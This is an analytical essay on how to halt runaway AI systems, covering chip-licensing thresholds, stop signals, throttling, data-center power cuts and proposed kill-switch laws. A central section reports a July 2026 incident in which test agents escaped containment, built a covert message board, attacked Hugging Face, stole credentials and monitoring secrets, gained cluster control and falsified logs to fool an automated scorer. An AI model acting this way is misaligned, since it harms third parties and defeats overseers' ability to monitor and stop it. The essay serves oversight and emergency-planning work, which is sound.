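Suppose that a license needs signatures from k of n signers. The chip keeps running as long as k of them sign, so a halt requires n − k + 1 refusals. With seven signers and a threshold of five, two refusals leave five signatures, which is enough, and three refusals leave four, which is not. The higher the renewal threshold, the easier it is to halt the chip:

| Signatures needed to renew (of 7) | Refusals that halt the chip |
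|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 |

A 5-of-7 renewal rule resembles a rule that needs three approvals to halt, because any three signers can block renewal. The major difference is that silence counts as a refusal. If signers are unsure whether an alarm is real, they can withhold their signatures while they investigate, and the chip stops if they haven't decided by the time the license runs out. This is an advantage in a loss of control, but it also means that chips in ordinary use can stop because three signers didn't respond in time.

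In the binomial model from the previous section, with an average response time of 30 minutes, at least five of seven signers answer within an hour 94.3 percent of the time. If they had to renew an hourly license by hand and got each request an hour before the deadline, they would miss 5.7 percent of the deadlines, or more than one a day. Hourly licenses are therefore realistic only if computers sign automatically and people step in to refuse. Automatic signing keeps the signing keys in constant use on connected machines, which makes them easier to steal.

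Frequent renewal also creates more chances for wrongful halts. If each signer independently and wrongly refuses 2 percent of renewals, three or more will refuse the same renewal about once in 3,800. On average, that would cause a wrongful halt every 158 days with hourly licenses, every ten years with daily ones and every 300 years with 30-day ones.

Licensing also makes a wrongful halt harder to end. Under the two-stage rule in the previous section, a halt expired unless signers extended it, so the system came back on if they deadlocked. With a license, the permission to run expires instead, and a deadlock among signers keeps the chips off. Automatic expiry therefore protects against a late halt but makes a wrongful one last longer.

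One remedy is to make it easier to keep the existing rules than to change them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic FlexHEG scheme in which every approver has to sign new firmware, but a majority can extend the current version. This prevents any one approver from using the threat of a shutdown to get its way. With seven approvers, it would take four refusals to halt the chips, and if firmware expired after three months, the halt could be up to three months away.

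A halt caused by refusals to sign is also harder to review afterward, because a missing signature proves very little, whereas a signature proves that somebody approved the license. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key. A court investigating a wrongful halt might not be able to tell a deliberate refusal from a lost message. Requiring signers to sign their refusals and give reasons would help, but only if they respond.

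### How the length of a license limits speed

Suppose each license lasts for a time L and the chip receives a new one just as the old one expires. Signers who refuse to renew must wait for the current license to expire before the chip stops. If the emergency is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, the wait averages L/2 and is never longer than L. These figures hold if the chip runs at full speed or measures real time.

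Shorter licenses reduce the wait, but they leave less time to repair a failed connection. An outage of the renewal service stops every chip whose license expires before the service returns. The last column of the next table gives the share of chips that a four-hour outage would stop if their expiry times are spread evenly. The growth column is for an emergency in which the harm doubles daily.

| License length | Average wait | Longest wait | Average growth in harm during the wait | Chips that a four-hour outage stops |
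|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5% | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 44% | 17% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 52-million-fold, if nothing limits it | 0.6% |

Daily licenses look tolerable for an emergency this slow. But if the harm doubles every 10 minutes, as in the previous section's fast emergency, it grows 15-fold on average and 64-fold at worst before even an hourly license expires.

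Renewing a license early protects the chip against outages, but it also keeps a refusal to renew from taking effect for just as long. Suppose a license lasts 24 hours and the owner renews it every hour. The chip then always has between 23 and 24 hours left, so it survives any outage shorter than 23 hours. But a refusal also takes at least 23 hours to stop the chip, even if it is running a dangerous system.

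*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leans toward reliability. Its calculations assume one or two licenses a day, but it recommends making each valid for long enough, perhaps days, to restore a broken connection. It also suggests backup channels such as satellite links or licenses delivered on storage devices. If licenses lasted three days, a chip would stop a day and a half, on average, after renewals ended. That is quick enough to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, or to stop a developer who defies a regulator for weeks, but much too slow to stop a system that is copying itself from machine to machine.

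There are also some technical reasons for longer licenses. One backup variant of the security block uses no cryptography and instead checks 50 bits of a stored secret for each license. Every license reveals some of the secret, so the design assumes monthly licenses. This variant guards against an attacker who breaks the encryption, but that attacker's chips could keep running for up to a month.

Licenses are also harder to deliver to data centers that are cut off from the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending frequent licenses through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only. This works if the chip only has to receive licenses. The main embedded design also has to send its nonces out, so it would need a second route.

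An authority that issues long licenses in normal times has to shorten them before an emergency, perhaps when a developer begins testing an unusually capable model. FlexHEG would let authorities change the interval between required updates, but a shorter license term applies only from a chip's next renewal. If chips already hold 30-day licenses, the shorter term could take up to 30 days to take effect.

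### Stop signals and throttling

An active disable signal tells the chip to stop immediately. In the previous section's model, getting three approvals takes 15 minutes on average, and sending the signal takes seconds. A daily license would take 12 hours on average to lapse. But the signal works only if the chip is connected and can verify the sender's authority, and the owner can block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that letting a time-limited license lapse is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches the flexHEG device".

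This objection is strongest when the owner is hostile. If an AI company has lost control of its own system, it probably wants the signal to get through, although the system might interfere with the network. A chip could use both methods, with the signal to stop it quickly and the license to stop it if the signal fails. Blocking the signal would then delay the halt until the license expired, and an attacker who cut the connection to keep the chip running would also cut off its renewals.

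The two methods fail differently when attackers get hold of the keys. Someone who steals enough keys to send a stop signal can shut down every chip that accepts it, which is part of Nvidia's objection to kill switches. Someone who steals license keys can only keep chips running, but destroying those keys can disable chips. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the chips become permanently unusable if every copy of the private key is lost. If seven signers each hold a separate key and five must sign, a thief needs five keys to license chips forever, but a saboteur can disable them by destroying only three. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

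Hardware throttling is a milder response than either method. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tested restrictions on the memory system of a simulated A100 chip. Some mostly slow a language model as it processes its input, and others mostly slow it as it generates its output. Cutting the on-chip cache, a small fast memory, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80 percent during input processing and 3 percent during output generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mostly slowed output generation. A responder who doesn't know what the system is doing would therefore want to use both kinds of restriction.

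The controls switch in a single clock cycle. The slowest takes full effect after about 80,000 cycles, which is under 60 microseconds at the A100's clock speed (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, which doesn't fit its own figures). Checking the signature on the order would probably take longer. In tests on six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing, the memory restrictions generally slowed programs much less than switching off some of the chip's processing cores, which slowed nearly everything. One of the restrictions also slowed a physics simulation that relied on the restricted memory.

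A measure that does less harm can reasonably require fewer approvals. In the fast emergency, harm doubles every 10 minutes. Suppose that an 80 percent slowdown makes it double every 50 minutes instead. If the first approval from seven signers throttles the system and the fifth halts it, the harm grows 2.2-fold on average before the halt, compared with 25-fold without throttling. A wrongful request approved by only one signer would slow the target but not stop it.

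Slowing a chip helps only to the extent that it also slows the harm. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for replies from other computers would lose less speed, and copies already on other machines would lose none. A capable system might also switch to a smaller, faster model. The paper counts that as a success because a weaker model is less dangerous, but a small model may be enough to keep an attack going. In a false alarm, a customer-service program might still work at a fifth of its speed, but a system that has to react in real time might not.

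The throttling paper leaves detection to others. It requires cryptographic proof that a trigger comes from a trusted authority, but it doesn't settle who that authority should be or how many people have to agree.

### Who signs

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, observes that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. The other proposals differ widely on who should hold it. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators, mainly so that one stolen key isn't enough to license chips. Petrie and colleagues consider a single government, any one of several governments, a majority, or all of them.

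Petrie and Aarne include a short program that counts valid signatures from different signers and accepts a firmware update once the count reaches a set threshold. They would require fewer signatures for a small change, such as adjusting a number within a preset range, than for replacing the whole system. The same idea would suit a graduated response, in which a few signers could lower a chip's speed within agreed limits but a larger group would have to approve anything harsher.

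When several countries control licensing, the number of signatures required determines which states can disable other states' chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making a license from any one of several major states sufficient, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of them to refuse. This protects each state from its rivals, but it also means that a government with a runaway AI system on its territory could keep licensing the chips alone, out of pride or disbelief. If every state had to sign, any one of them could disable all the others' chips by refusing. With three states and a 2-of-3 rule, two have to refuse together, which is safer for the third only if those two aren't allied against it.

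The same work predicts that major states will insist on a veto over new rules so that the others can't outvote them. It counts n − k votes as enough to block a new rule, though the exact number is n − k + 1. A veto over rules is defensive because it keeps things as they are. But if the same voting threshold applies to license renewals, a state with that veto could also block renewals and shut down all the licensed chips by itself. States that negotiate for a veto over rules should therefore be careful not to grant one over renewals as well, which they could do by setting separate thresholds for the two.

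According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the control that remote disablement would give a few countries, above all the United States, is a bigger obstacle to it than any technical problem. The survey contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and can't switch them off remotely. Sharing the authority among several countries might answer the objection, but the survey found only concepts for this and no detailed design.

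Emergencies get even less attention. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats the decision to authorize as outside its scope. Petrie wants regulators to keep the ability to halt chips in an emergency but gives no procedure for doing so, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the question of issuing licenses mainly to policymakers. The 2026 survey lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open problem in shared control of training runs. For licenses, this may be the most important choice, because an attacker who cuts off the signers can keep a dangerous system running if silence counts as consent, or turn off everyone's chips if it counts as refusal.

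## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and how it was stopped

The proposals for licensed chips contain little about emergencies, but OpenAI's technical report on a real one gives the times of many steps to the minute. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI eventually used its own systems to stop the agents, without any special feature in the chips.

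The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for this test to measure a model's full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended,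 and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer, although they had already worked out answers it would have accepted.

### Warnings before the attack

In mid-May, agents began leaving one another messages in a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. By May 26, some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, but OpenAI's report doesn't say what the team did about them.

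On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's report says they "advised" this, so someone else may have made the decision.

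The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, and a rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 that day (all times are UTC), and by 00:06 on July 8 agents were on the internet again. Later on July 8, they built a new message board by a different method.

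The halt on July 5 was quick, but it ended before OpenAI understood the problem. The responders had repaired a security flaw and deleted the messages. But OpenAI had trained the experimental model while the earlier board existed, and the model's agents still tended to look for such channels. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the board. A halt that expires automatically could also end before responders understand the problem.

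### How the attack ended

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 0 |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents break into an outside system, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal | 1 day 8 hours |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face | 3 days 5 hours |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once | 4 days 1 hour |
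| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face, after it cut off access | 5 days 14 hours |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity on its own systems | 11 days 12 hours |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 11 days 18 hours |

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack on Hugging Face. The biggest drop in activity came early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but doesn't know which one. OpenAI's list of key events has no entry for it.

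Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on Monday, July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders spread through its systems over the weekend and that the company detected them "earlier this week", but doesn't give the hour. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later account, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

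Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. It doesn't say how much time it lost.

OpenAI still didn't know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. On July 20, while investigating the previous day's alert, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI learned that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly on July 21.

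### Which part of the response took longest

Detection took by far the longest. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the halt eleven and a half days after the agents first accessed the internet on July 8. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, 2 percent of the total time. The monitoring performed worse than these figures suggest, because the alert concerned new activity inside OpenAI and not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also concludes that the monitoring was inadequate.

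Measured from the June 27 alert, though, the decision to halt took longest. Responders had found the message board by then, 22 days before the halt, and judged that the run could continue. Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face started on or after July 7. But it might have led OpenAI to look harder at its agents' behavior before launching the later ones.

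The public record doesn't show who authorized the halt on July 19, or whether the responders needed anyone's approval. It also doesn't show how much of the five and a half hours went to investigating, deciding and getting consent. Responders spent some of that time working out that the strange activity came from ExploitGym. The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the report doesn't give the time when someone first looked at it.

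It is unclear whether responders needed approval to shut systems down. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or terminating activity, which suggests that staff had been unsure who could do so. But responders took the compromised service offline on July 5, the same day they found the problem, and the only approval in the public timeline is the one on July 7 to restart the experiments.

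Even a strict approval rule would have added little to the total time. In the earlier model with seven signers, collecting five approvals takes 33 minutes on average, which would have added about a tenth to the five and a half hours and 0.2 percent to the time since the agents reached the internet.

Execution was slower than the first stop suggests. OpenAI moved from narrow measures to broad ones over ten days:

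- **July 19 and 20:** It stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board storage areas and cut the research environment's outbound network access.
- **July 23:** By this date, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the experimental model's family.
- **July 25:** It stopped all training and use of the experimental model and of models derived from it.
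- **July 29:** It found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use.

OpenAI had full control of its own computers, but it took six days to find a model it thought it had already switched off. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. The tool would make shutdowns faster to carry out, whatever the rule for approving them.

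### Stop controls on the same systems as the AI

The activity on July 19 came partly from agents running on another unreleased model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Halting the first group of agents would not have prevented this, because stolen keys remain usable until someone revokes them.

The agents also got much further after the alert. Two hours and 40 minutes later, at 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines, and they later gained administrator control of the whole cluster. Anyone with that control can usually start, stop and delete programs on the machines, and responders need the same powers to halt the agents. The agents could have used them to restart themselves, lock out the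 responders or shut down other people's work.

OpenAI's report contains no sign that the agents tried to resist the halt. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. METR found the same in the transcripts it saw, but it investigated only the period up to July 13. The halt on July 19 is therefore weak evidence of how well the same controls would work against a system trying to avoid shutdown.

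A stop control is safer if the AI's machines never hold the credentials it relies on, and if it acts from outside those machines, for example at a separate network gateway or the power supply. OpenAI warns that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself" and is adding firewalls that a compromised program can't change. It doesn't say whether its new shutdown tool will run on separate systems.

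The same concern applies to approval thresholds and chip licenses. If signers send their approvals through the affected cluster, an agent that controls the cluster can block them. A license that expires avoids this problem, since the agent would need to forge a signature to keep running. But agents in this incident obtained a signing key on July 13, others recovered it on July 19, and both groups used it to forge administrator credentials. Very short licenses require automatic signing, so the signing system would have to keep its keys well out of the agents' reach.

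Records kept for later review need the same protection. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's dataset falsified some of the records of their own actions, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the transcripts it received from OpenAI contained falsified entries. OpenAI also did not copy the message board for METR until July 20, after agents had gained administrator access. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

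### Faster authority or better detection

The events of July 19 are the main argument for faster unilateral authority. Along with its new 30-minute pause rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding dangerous activity. If both had applied that day, the responders would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes the responders could already tell which runs to pause. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people on call don't answer, so that a lack of response leads to a halt, as it does with a chip license.

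But the authority to order a halt would not have helped Hugging Face, because no alert led anyone at OpenAI to consider one between July 8 and July 13. The main attack looks more like a failure of detection. OpenAI's estimate of how much sooner its new monitoring would have raised the alarm also supports this reading, although the company made the estimate after studying the attack.

On June 27 the tool worked and people investigated, but the run continued, so detection alone doesn't explain what happened. Giving those people more power would not have changed their minds. The new pause rule might have led to a halt, because they had just confirmed that the alarm was real. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for changing the default when staff are unsure than for changing who may decide.

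The incident provides much less evidence about control by outsiders. OpenAI owned the agents, the computers and the switches, and it would have lost some research time if it had halted the agents by mistake. It could therefore give its on-call staff broad powers with little risk that anyone would abuse them. The incident did not test any safeguard against abuse by a government.

An outside authority would also have needed to know whose computers to stop, and that week it could not have addressed an order to anyone. Hugging Face didn't know who the attackers were when it cut them off on July 13, and three days later it still couldn't name the model behind them. A shutdown bill reached Congress days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the incident did not prompt its first draft, which is dated July 13 according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

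## Cutting a data center's power without authority arranged in advance

If officials know which building a runaway AI system is running in and the company responsible can't or won't stop it, they may want to cut the building's electricity. An October 2026 white paper by Colgan and colleagues found that US officials could not do this quickly within the law, and explains in detail where an attempt would stall. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), the problem is mainly legal. The rules for the grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site at a moment's notice, or for an event inside one building that harms people thousands of miles away.

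Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilization. The white paper therefore focuses on a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and officials would probably still feel bound by the law.

### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues put a power cut last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

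| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The AI's developer, or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
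| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | One missed connection is enough for the agent, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

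Officials would reach the sixth step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system is operating by itself. The system might have used the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. People might also fail to agree in time that they had lost control.

All of this is very unlikely to happen at once by chance, but a capable system could cause it by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. In the earlier model of seven signers, a shared failure had a fixed 5 percent probability, but here an adversary would be trying to cause one.

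Disagreement is likely even without deception, since loss of control comes in degrees, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) stress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers five warning levels that governments could adopt beforehand. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. A government could use these levels to decide when to put lawyers and utilities on call. They would help less with deciding whether a particular agent had to be stopped immediately.

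### A fine-tuned agent in rented space

In the white paper's hypothetical, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data center, whose operator provides space and power to many customers.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It feeds the firm false logs, and the monitoring shows nothing wrong.

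The first three steps fail because the firm can't see the problem, nobody can revoke credentials they don't know about, and the developer's license lets it restrict what the firm builds but gives it no control over the running agent. The building's operator could still switch off the machines, but it sees a customer who pays its bills. If it cuts the customer off on a stranger's word and the stranger is wrong, it may be sued.

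Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a power cut could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is harder than finding a giant AI data center, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. The sites that could host a dangerous agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

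### Why the machines keep running

Data centers keep running after a grid failure because their owners spend heavily to ensure it. The white paper cites two recent events in which data centers kept running. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, has recorded three large transfers to backup power in Virginia since 2024.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* examines the first of them. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a failed part on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts moved to their own power. The utility had not disconnected any of them. Their own controls did it, in roughly this order:

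1. Batteries take over at once when the grid voltage drops. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead.
2. If the grid voltage recovers, most battery systems switch back automatically.
3. If it doesn't, the batteries last long enough to start a backup generator.
4. Some sites also count the dips. After about three in a minute, they move to backup and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand.

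Because of the counting rule, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. On July 22, 2026, a larger group of data centers, drawing about 3,800 megawatts, did the same after a single line failed. That was nearly 4 percent of the power PJM was supplying at the time.

A deliberate cut would trigger the same equipment. The utility controls the feed from the grid, while the data center operator controls the batteries and generators. An operator that cooperates can switch off the machines itself, so the sixth step, cutting the feed, is needed only if the operator refuses. In that case, the generators start and the agent keeps working until the fuel runs out.

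Cutting off a very large site can also disturb the power supply to other customers. When demand suddenly disappears, voltage and frequency rise across the grid, and in July 2026 PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. A utility would want to warn the grid operator first, which adds another call.

New grid rules will probably not change much here. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets, ordered NERC in July 2026 to write enforceable standards for data centers, and Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November. Grid operators want data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, and PJM expects standards for this in 2027. Those standards would not stop a data center's generators from starting when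 the utility cuts the feed for good.

### How quickly a court could act

If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the most realistic way to force a shutdown. An order addressed to the data center operator also avoids the problem of backup power, because the operator can turn off everything in the building or only the racks that the firm leases.

The fastest order available in federal court is a temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. It lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. The other side can also ask the court to lift it after giving two days' notice. The procedure already combines delegated authority, since one judge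 acts alone, with automatic expiry and later review at a fuller hearing.

There is no standard time for getting a court order, and Rule 65 sets no deadline for the judge to rule. A judge may rule within hours in an urgent case, but a contested request can take days. For example, if lawyers need four hours to collect sworn statements, the judge needs two to rule, and delivering the order and switching off the machines takes two more, the whole process takes eight hours. A slower case might take three days.

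| How the harm grows | After 8 hours | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, 300 victims in three weeks | 5 more victims | 43 more victims |
| Doubling every day | 1.3 times as much | 8 times as much |
| Doubling every 10 minutes | 48 doublings | 432 doublings |

In the first row, which roughly matches the white paper's hypothetical, going to court looks workable, because eight hours is less than 2 percent of the three weeks the agent has already been at work. For an agent that spreads in minutes, a court would be too slow to help.

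Eight hours may still be optimistic, because someone has to assemble the evidence. The firm's logs are false, so the proof would have to come from the victims, and a judge with no technical background would have to decide whether scattered break-ins at hospitals and utilities point to one customer in one building. The lawyers also have to name a person or company in the request and identify a law that it is breaking. If the agent can read the firm's email, notifying the firm could also alert the agent, so the lawyers would have a good reason to ask for an order without notice.

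### Delay without protection

The hypothetical has no approval threshold, but many parties can delay the shutdown. The developer can cite its license, and the firm can cite its clean logs. The operator has a contract to honor, and the utility has no rule requiring it to disconnect a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing.

Suppose five parties must be satisfied one after another, and each takes four hours on average. The halt then takes an average of 20 hours. Now suppose a designed panel of seven equally slow people receives the request at the same time, and any five must approve it. Getting those five approvals would take 4.4 hours on average.

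The extra time doesn't provide better protection against a wrongful halt. None of the five parties is responsible for judging whether the halt is justified, and each has reason to think first about its own liability. Although an official who follows the law may have to persuade all five, one who is willing to ignore it only has to pressure the operator into complying.

Congress divided responsibility for electricity, giving FERC the job of writing market rules and leaving the states considerable authority over power plants. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, argues that an emergency order from the Energy Department departed significantly from this division. If even an order about producing electricity is open to that objection, a federal order to cut off a data center because of its software would almost certainly be challenged in court.

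The power cuts that lawmakers have arranged in advance are for electricity shortages. In June 2025 Texas enacted a law requiring regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users, including data centers, during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. During a 2021 storm, millions of Texans had lost power and heat while industrial sites stayed online, according to The Spokesman-Review. To prepare for shortages, the Energy Department also issued six emergency authorizations to two grid operators between May and July 2026, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. The operators said they had not yet needed to use them.

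The Texas law shows that a legislature can decide beforehand who must disconnect and what counts as an emergency. But it would work poorly against a runaway agent, because a data center that switches to its own generators relieves the grid as much as needed while its AI keeps running.

### Who decides and who carries it out

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it. Despite that focus, questions about the decision remain open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who would use the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

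The complaint about execution is stronger, although there is at least one plan for carrying out a shutdown. DW describes a bill, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, under which the AI company itself would disable or throttle the processes that a rogue agent depends on. But the bill works at the second and third steps of the ladder, where the developer has no control in the hypothetical. The duty would fall on the right company, the one running the agent, but because its logs were falsified, it would find nothing to shut down.

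### Planning and exercises

Much of the delay comes from questions that people could answer before an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) approach the problem as one of emergency planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report from which the white paper takes its definition of loss of control. They recommend that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and adopt secure-by-design principles, which make security part of a system from the start.

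At a colocation site, planning could begin with the lease. The operator and its customer could agree on who may request a shutdown, what evidence the operator will accept, and whom to call next if the first person doesn't answer. They could also write down which breakers feed which machines and how to keep the generators from starting. Under those terms, the operator could cut the power without breaking its contract, and a judge might have much less to decide.

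Officials have begun to rehearse the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a government response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

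Exercises with ministers can reveal confusion over who is in charge, but not whether a technician on the night shift knows how to stop the generators. Testing that would require a drill at a real site, with the operator, the utility and a government lawyer on the phone and each step timed.

### Agents that can move

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues analyze only agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They concede that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can relocate faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

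An AI agent may not need long to copy itself out of the data center. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. The copy would need suitable chips to run on, but an agent that collects payments could rent them, perhaps in another country. A court order that took eight hours to obtain might arrive after the agent had also started running somewhere else.

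Cutting the network first would help if the agent hasn't already left. A colocation operator can unplug the cables to one customer's machines in minutes, which keeps the agent there while a court considers a longer shutdown. If the alarm turns out to be false, the operator can plug the cables back in.

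## Shutdown orders proposed in Congress and in California

The officials in the power-cut hypothetical had to go to court because no law let them order a shutdown themselves. In the second half of 2026, lawmakers in Washington and advisers to California's governor proposed giving officials that power. The AI company would carry out the order with its own controls, so the shutdown wouldn't require special chips or depend on the electricity supply. It would work only if the company obeyed and still controlled the system.

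### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) sets out its procedure in the most detail. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office also posted a draft dated July 13, but some details may have changed before the bill was introduced.

The draft would first make companies build a working switch. Within 90 days of the law's passage, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require them to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

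- stop a model from running
- cut off all its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the whole system down

The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, with steps such as throttling a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving operations to a backup could make a wrongful halt much less harmful, since a hospital that can fall back on last year's model can keep working, with some loss of quality. The department could still decide not to require any of these steps. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due 90 days after the compulsory rule.

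The duties would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company would be covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The department would update both definitions every year.

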